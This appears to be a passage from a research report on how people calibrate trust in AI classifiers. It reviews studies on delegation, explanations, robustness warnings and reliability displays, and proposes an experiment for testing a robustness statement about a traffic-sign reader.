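Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, did measure choices. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin picture showed cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could make it themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers.

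Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called "lemons", about 15%. All the good systems had a high accuracy score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had poor training data. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw only the accuracy score. Another group of 30 people, for whom nine of the ten systems were bad, saw both accuracy and data quality, so they could always identify the good one.

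The accuracy score was most useful when bad systems were rare. The last column below converts the participants' earnings into correct answers:

| Bad systems out of ten | Good systems among those with a high score | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when people saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

People who saw the score did better than people who saw nothing because they chose better systems when they delegated. They did not delegate more often, so a study that recorded only how often people used AI would have missed this benefit.

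Full information helped much more, adding about three correct answers per ten decisions in the market with nine bad systems. Participants who had it could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident in their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI.

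They also state that their measure of quality did not include robustness, but suggest that later studies could add it. A high accuracy score on a bad system poses a similar problem, because a buyer who saw only clean accuracy would usually prefer an ordinary classifier to a robust one.

The experiment is a better model of a fleet operator choosing a product than of a driver using one. Participants who refused to delegate to a good system usually lost money, but a driver who reads every road sign instead of relying on the display is following the advice in the driver's statement. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a good decision for each audience before they test a statement.

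### Explanations and warnings

An explanation that shows which part of a picture influenced the classifier might help people spot an attack. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. Their attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. They then showed each altered picture, with the classifier's wrong label, to five online workers and asked whether the label was relevant.

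The workers agreed with 22.01% of the labels when they saw the whole picture. In a separate test, held three days apart, workers saw only the eight regions that most supported the classifier's answer, and agreement was higher, at 30.80%. Stock and Cisse interpret this as a benefit because the explanation made the classifier's mistakes seem more reasonable.

The same result is mostly a warning for someone who has to catch mistakes. Some of the labels were legitimate, because a photograph can contain several objects and the official label names only one. But when workers accepted a label only after seeing the explanation, the label usually did not seem correct for the whole picture. Part of the increase may also have come from hiding the rest of the picture, which people needed to reject the label. A product that showed the explanation beside the full picture might do better, but this would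 need a new test.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, came closer to testing a robustness statement. They recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom without medical expertise and showed each of them 15 pictures of skin lesions that an AI system had assessed. Each picture came with a melanoma score, a map of the regions that had influenced it, and a reliability score measuring how closely the picture resembled the system's training data.

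The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- examples in which the system was confident
- examples in which it was not confident
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a warning that small distortions such as blurring, rotation or a change in brightness could greatly change the prediction

They then compared people's judgements of each prediction with the system's performance. Only the warning about distortions reliably affected calibration, and only for judgements about individual cases. Calibration did not steadily improve over the 15 cases. The set of pictures people saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction they read.

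The warning described ordinary distortions, not perturbations chosen by an attacker, and the study measured ratings and estimates rather than decisions. Participants also struggled to distinguish between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, so a questionnaire that asks about all three may get nearly the same answer to each.

### Reliability displays and taking over from a car

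A reliability display shows the user a current estimate of how well the system is working. For a driver, the most important result is whether the display leads them to take over in time. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, tested this with 59 drivers in a simulator. The simulated car drove itself through snow, and one group saw a continuous display of its ability to keep doing so.

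Drivers with the display trusted the car less but took control faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road. Judged by a trust questionnaire alone, the display would have seemed to make the system less appealing, but the takeover times showed a benefit.

This result doesn't carry over directly to altered signs. A car can often detect snow, so the display can warn the driver in time. If the display gives no warning during an attack, a driver who has learned to look away until it changes could be worse off than a driver with no display. A test of a reliability display should therefore include errors that the display fails to signal.

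Experience can also work against a written warning. *Position* (2025), a paper on how people respond to attacks on AI systems, argues that people base their trust mainly on the performance they observe, and that a few conspicuous errors quickly reduce it. In the invented fleet example, stickers cause about three errors for every 10,000 signs. A driver who passes 100 signs a day would see about one of these errors a month, but one or two ordinary errors every day. The driver would learn very little about stickers from daily driving, so the statement has to provide that information.

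### A protocol for testing the statement

Searches found no experiment that told people how well a classifier resists attack and then measured their decisions, but the searches were too limited to prove that none exists. A manufacturer or regulator could run such an experiment with the invented statements for the sign reader.

A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of four groups. The first gets no statement, the second gets the two-sentence warning for drivers, the third gets the public summary with its counts, and the fourth gets a single overall grade. Comparing the other groups with the first separates the effect of each statement from what people would have done anyway, which the Swiss survey of labels could not do.

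**Comprehension questions.** Before they make any decisions, participants who read the public summary answer questions such as these:

1. On how many of 1,000 approaches to signs with stickers was the display correct? (700)
2. Does this mean that the display will be wrong for 30% of the signs you pass? (No)
3. Did the laboratory test the car at night? (No)
4. If the display says 50 and the road sign says 30, which should you follow? (The road sign)

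The second question identifies people who confuse the result of an attack test with the risk on an ordinary journey. People who read only the two-sentence warning answer the fourth question, because the warning contains no counts.

Researchers should keep people who answer comprehension questions wrongly in the main analysis. Erlei and colleagues admitted only participants who answered every question correctly, which was reasonable for a study of how people use information they understand. But a manufacturer needs to know what happens when it gives the statement to everyone, including people who misread it. Excluding them would also make a confusing statement look better than it is, because only its most careful readers would remain.

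**Decisions on signs.** Participants then watch 24 short clips filmed from the driver's seat and choose a speed or decide whether to stop after each one. The clips combine two kinds of sign with two kinds of display:

| | Display correct | Display wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sign | 12 clips: does the statement make people ignore a good display? | 4 clips: do people notice ordinary errors? |
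| Altered sign | 4 clips: do people assume that every sticker causes an error? | 4 clips: do people reject the result of an attack? |

If every altered sign came with a wrong display, participants could score well by ignoring the display whenever they saw a sticker. That rule would be wrong for the invented sign reader, which read the sign correctly with 14 of the 20 sticker patterns.

Participants should see the road sign only briefly. With unlimited time to study it, they would have no reason to use the display, but they need to see it to be able to detect an error. Researchers can run a short pilot study to find a viewing time that makes the task difficult but possible. They should not tell participants after each clip whether they were right, because participants would quickly learn to expect errors that are rare in traffic.

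The researchers report separately how often people followed correct displays and how often they rejected wrong ones. A single average can hide a harmful trade-off between the two. Suppose a warning raises the rejection of wrong displays from 30% to 60% but lowers the following of correct ones from 90% to 80%. The average of the two rates rises from 60% to 70%, which looks like a success even though people follow correct displays less often.

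In the invented fleet's traffic, however, the display is right for about 98.5% of signs, so the warning would lower the share of good decisions from about 89% to 80%. It would be worthwhile only if following a wrong display did at least 22 times as much harm as ignoring a correct one. That could be true of a missed stop sign but probably not of a small error in a speed limit. The researchers should set the largest acceptable fall in correct reliance before they see the results.

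**Enough participants.** To compare two groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct decisions in the two groups. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance, or power, of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a rise from 60% to 70%, the formula gives about 350 people per group, or 1,400 for all four. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would require almost 1,500 per group.

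The formula assumes one decision per person. Collecting several decisions from each person adds information, but less than collecting the same number from different people, because someone who misses one wrong display is more likely to miss another. With four decisions each and a correlation of 0.3 between them, about 170 people per group would be enough. The correlation is a guess until a pilot study measures it, so planning for 350 people per group is safer. If the researchers compare each of the three statements with no statement and want to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, they need about 470 per group.

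Two weeks after the first test, the same people watch new clips without seeing the statement again. This checks whether the warning has a lasting effect, which matters because drivers may read it only when they buy the car. If 30% of participants don't come back, the researchers need about 500 per group at the start to finish with 350. They should also compare those who return with those who don't, since people who remember the warning may be more willing to take part again.

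Researchers can use clips to measure what people choose, but not how quickly they brake. They should therefore test the most successful statement in a driving simulator, where they can record where drivers look, when they take over and whether they stop in time. This doesn't require altering a sign on a public road.

Fleet managers need a different task. Researchers can give them statements for two sign readers, describe a fleet's traffic, and ask which product they would buy and what restrictions they would set. The researchers can work out beforehand which product would cause less harm. Finding 350 fleet managers for each group is unrealistic, so a smaller study could give each manager several pairs of products and vary the form of the statement between pairs. Researchers can then interview the managers to find out which line of the statement led to a wrong choice.

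Hospitals could use the same design with scans, some of them altered, and ask clinicians for a diagnosis with and without the statement. The study should test whether clinicians examine the scan independently and act on warnings from the hospital's file checks. Erlei and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists made better decisions when the AI's signal was certain but failed to adjust their beliefs properly when it was uncertain. A statement with only general advice to be careful may therefore change little, so the study should compare it with one that specifies when to seek a second reading.
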